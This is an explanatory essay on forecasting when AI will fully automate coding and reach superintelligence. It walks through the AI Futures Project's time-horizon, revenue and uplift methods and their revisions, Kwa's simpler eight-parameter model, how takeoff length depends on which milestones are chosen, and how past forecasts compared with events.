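The original method used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. If AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours, its 80% time horizon is three hours. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons and guessed how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace a company's programmers.

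The 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If an automated coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 9.4 more times, which would take until mid-2029 at four months per doubling. Requiring three working years instead would add only about six months, while slowing the doublings from 4 months to 5.5 would add more than a year.

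The larger uncertainty is whether the doublings will keep taking the same time. AI that can do anything a person can do, however long it takes, would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so the forecasters expect the doublings to get faster at some point. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time instead moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When METR varied the parameter that controls this, the date moved from 2028 to 2049. Evidence about today's time horizons can't settle the question, because most of the disagreement is about how the trend will change later.

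Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August.

One forecasting method uses revenue to estimate when a company will first have an automated coder. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and they guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. That threshold is hard to guess, but if revenue grows sixfold a year, setting it ten times too high would make the forecast only about 15 months too late. Revenue also depends on things besides AI ability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each sale.

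The forecasters prefer the other new method, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo wanted to use uplift in December but lacked the data. The main advantage of this method is that people have a better idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide than of how long its time horizon would be.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project admits that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before choosing his values for it.

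### The uplift forecast, step by step

The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help at all, so the part above one is the benefit. The number of doublings still needed is:

doublings = log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the benefit (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

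Changing one or two of the inputs gives quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 32x | 17 | January 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
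| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement matters least, because raising it from 20x to the full model's 32x for the automated coder adds only 0.7 doublings. The forecasters used 20x in the simple version because the full model doesn't account for AI being able to complete some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

Today's uplift matters more, especially near the bottom of the range. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey and is probably too high.

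The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The benefit had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives about three and a half months. But the 1.25x figure was a median among some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x figure was an average over a different group. The trend would also be distorted if staff had become more enthusiastic between surveys, though it would not change much if they always overestimated their uplift by the same proportion. Kokotajlo used five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true trend was slower than the surveys suggested.

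In the full model, the doubling time can shrink as AI gets close to doing all coding tasks, and the growth of compute and staff changes. While AI is still far from the automated coder threshold, though, the model's path is close to the simple exponential.

### Why the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027*, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones:

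| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026, automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, automated coder | Little change | Little change |
| November 2026, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Forecast dates moved later in December 2025, mostly because of better modelling. With Lifland's median parameters and accelerating time horizons, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the model behind *AI 2027* and in December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it fully automated coding. The old model did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the help from AI at intermediate levels. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised estimates of the time-horizon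 trend each added about a year.

The April revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports that new models had kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He made this change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so it reflects a new judgement about what time horizons mean rather than a new measurement.

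In August, the new methods for estimating when an automated coder will arrive barely changed the forecasts. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they had not thought much about this, and some of them had assumed no slowdown. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%.

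METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to the largest recent change. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that overall AI progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so the forecast implies fully automated coding by then too.

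Cotra's estimate of a 10x uplift for Anthropic's researchers points in the same direction. If programmers were already ten times as fast in October 2026, the benefit would need to grow only from 9 to 19 to reach Kokotajlo's requirement. That is just over one doubling, which would take five to six months and put the automated coder in spring 2027. Coding has probably sped up more than research as a whole, so the date could be earlier.

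But this revision depends heavily on one assessment of one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic were improving its models only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have sped up progress 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had predicted for the year. So the central estimate is a good reason to expect these milestones much sooner, but the low end of METR's range would justify almost no change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

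### METR's simpler model

It is difficult to tell which assumptions produce a forecast when a model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built a model with eight, which METR published in February 2026 as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He spent about 15 hours on it and does not put much weight on the exact date it predicts.

Kwa's threshold is the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the remaining tasks, and the automated ones are so fast that they take no time. By Amdahl's law, the effective amount of labour is then *L*/(1 − *f*), where *L* is human labour. At 50% automation each researcher gets twice as much done, and at 99% a hundred times as much. Software efficiency *S* grows according to:

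growth rate of *S* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*C* is compute, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kwa's values for α, the exponent on labour, range from about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.25, a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes software improve only about three times as fast. In this model, 99% automation therefore speeds up software progress much less than one might expect, although growing compute adds to the effect.

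The share of automated tasks depends on effective compute, *C* × *S*:

*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*CS*/*E*)^*v*

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* describes how readily greater ability turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the left-hand side from 1 to 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*). Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2, which implies growth of between about a thousandfold and about 240 million-fold.

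That range alone produces several years of uncertainty. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If AI could already do half the tasks then, and growth stayed at that rate, AI would be able to do 99% of them between late 2028 and mid-2033. In the full model, automation also speeds up software progress, and growth in compute slows after 2029. Its median date is 2032.

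Kwa deliberately made some assumptions cautious. In his model, AI never automates every task, automated work can't substitute for the work people still do, and time horizons play no part. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to support such precise conclusions, and that direct estimates of uplift would give a narrower range of dates. The AI Futures Project also shifted towards uplift in August, giving it the most weight. However, Kwa brings the date forward by setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at one, which means a shortage of either never caps progress.

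Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This seems too strong. His model leaves out research taste, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive well after 99% of tasks are automated if the last 1% includes choosing what to study. He also could not check the model against the past, because AI did so little research before 2025. The model does show that dates in the early 2030s do not require full automation, accelerating time horizons or superhuman taste. The forecasts for 2027 need more than the trends Kwa assumed in February.

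### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland's version of its model gave a 26% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 43% chance that it would last less than three years. He then adjusted these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model left out.

The main omission was the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These loops take longer to start than software research, so the adjustment adds 17 points to the three-year figure but only 4 to the one-year figure. If better taste is not enough to keep progress accelerating, more and better chips could still bring superintelligence within three years. Lifland also thought that companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs less compute. After these changes,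 he still gave a 40% chance that takeoff would last three years or more.

In August, Halstead handled the same omission more crudely for the period from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In each simulation, he capped this period at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some research steps must happen in sequence for reasons nobody has modelled. Because of the caps, at least a quarter of his simulations finish within two years whatever the other parameters are, so this part of his forecast comes more from his own judgement than from the model.

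Another change in August made the model's predicted takeoff slower. The model now includes the time needed to train a new system before it can use better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland, mainly because he thinks research taste will improve faster as effective compute grows. In August, his value for the parameter controlling this was 3. Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing the P-Zero results, and Halstead chose about 2.7.

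In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when a superhuman coder arrives earlier. In 17% of the December simulations, better taste alone made each doubling of research uplift take less than about 70% as long as the last, which is at least as fast as *AI 2027* assumed. The share was 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. If coding automation comes early because AI research is easy to speed up, the rest of the takeoff should be fast too. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link, because companies that cross the threshold later will have more chips and might progress faster afterwards.

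### The same takeoff can look slow or fast

Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff is fast, because they start and stop the clock at different milestones. Suppose AI reached these milestones on these invented dates:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, by value | January 2026 |
| Automated coder | January 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | October 2028 |
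| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2029 |
| Superintelligence | October 2029 |
| AI production parity | January 2034 |

Takeoff to superintelligence lasts a year if measured from the superhuman AI researcher and 21 months if measured from the automated coder. A definition like Davidson's, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, would give more than three years. Someone who cared about when machines could keep the hardware industry going would count more than five years from the superhuman AI researcher to production parity, and might call takeoff slow. If economic growth did not pick up until robots were building factories, an economist might say in October 2029 that takeoff had not started.

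Takeoff looks faster when measured from a later starting point, because the slow early progress isn't counted. This matters when people use "slow takeoff" to mean that there will be time to respond. In this example, a company's regulators might have three years of visible warning, but only one year between the point where human researchers stop mattering and superintelligence.

A general slowdown in AI progress would both delay takeoff and lengthen it. *AI 2027* depicted full coding automation leading to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was going about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting about a year later and lasting about 18 months instead of 12. They expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which would delay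 takeoff further, before counting any speed-up from AI. By July they thought the pace was closer to 75%.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against events in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

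Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 94% by September.

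Todd attributes part of his error to the way benchmark scores rise. When AI improves steadily, the same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% can later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%. He had also been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older, slower one.

The errors went in both directions. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Forecasts over shorter periods have also been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on two other tests and about right on a fourth, but expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where AI reached 82%. Todd's results therefore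 give good reason to expect AI progress somewhat sooner than the typical forecast, but they don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They were mainly wrong about what AI could do on well-defined tasks. This fits the view that AI reaches narrow thresholds well before broad ones, and someone who judged AI progress by its economic effects would have missed most of it.

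Success in predicting benchmark scores is only limited evidence that a forecaster can predict when a threshold will be reached. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, a forecaster has to predict both how fast the scores will rise and what score is enough. So far, only the first kind of prediction has been tested against events. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher will be a test of both by the end of 2027, if someone outside the companies can tell whether one exists.
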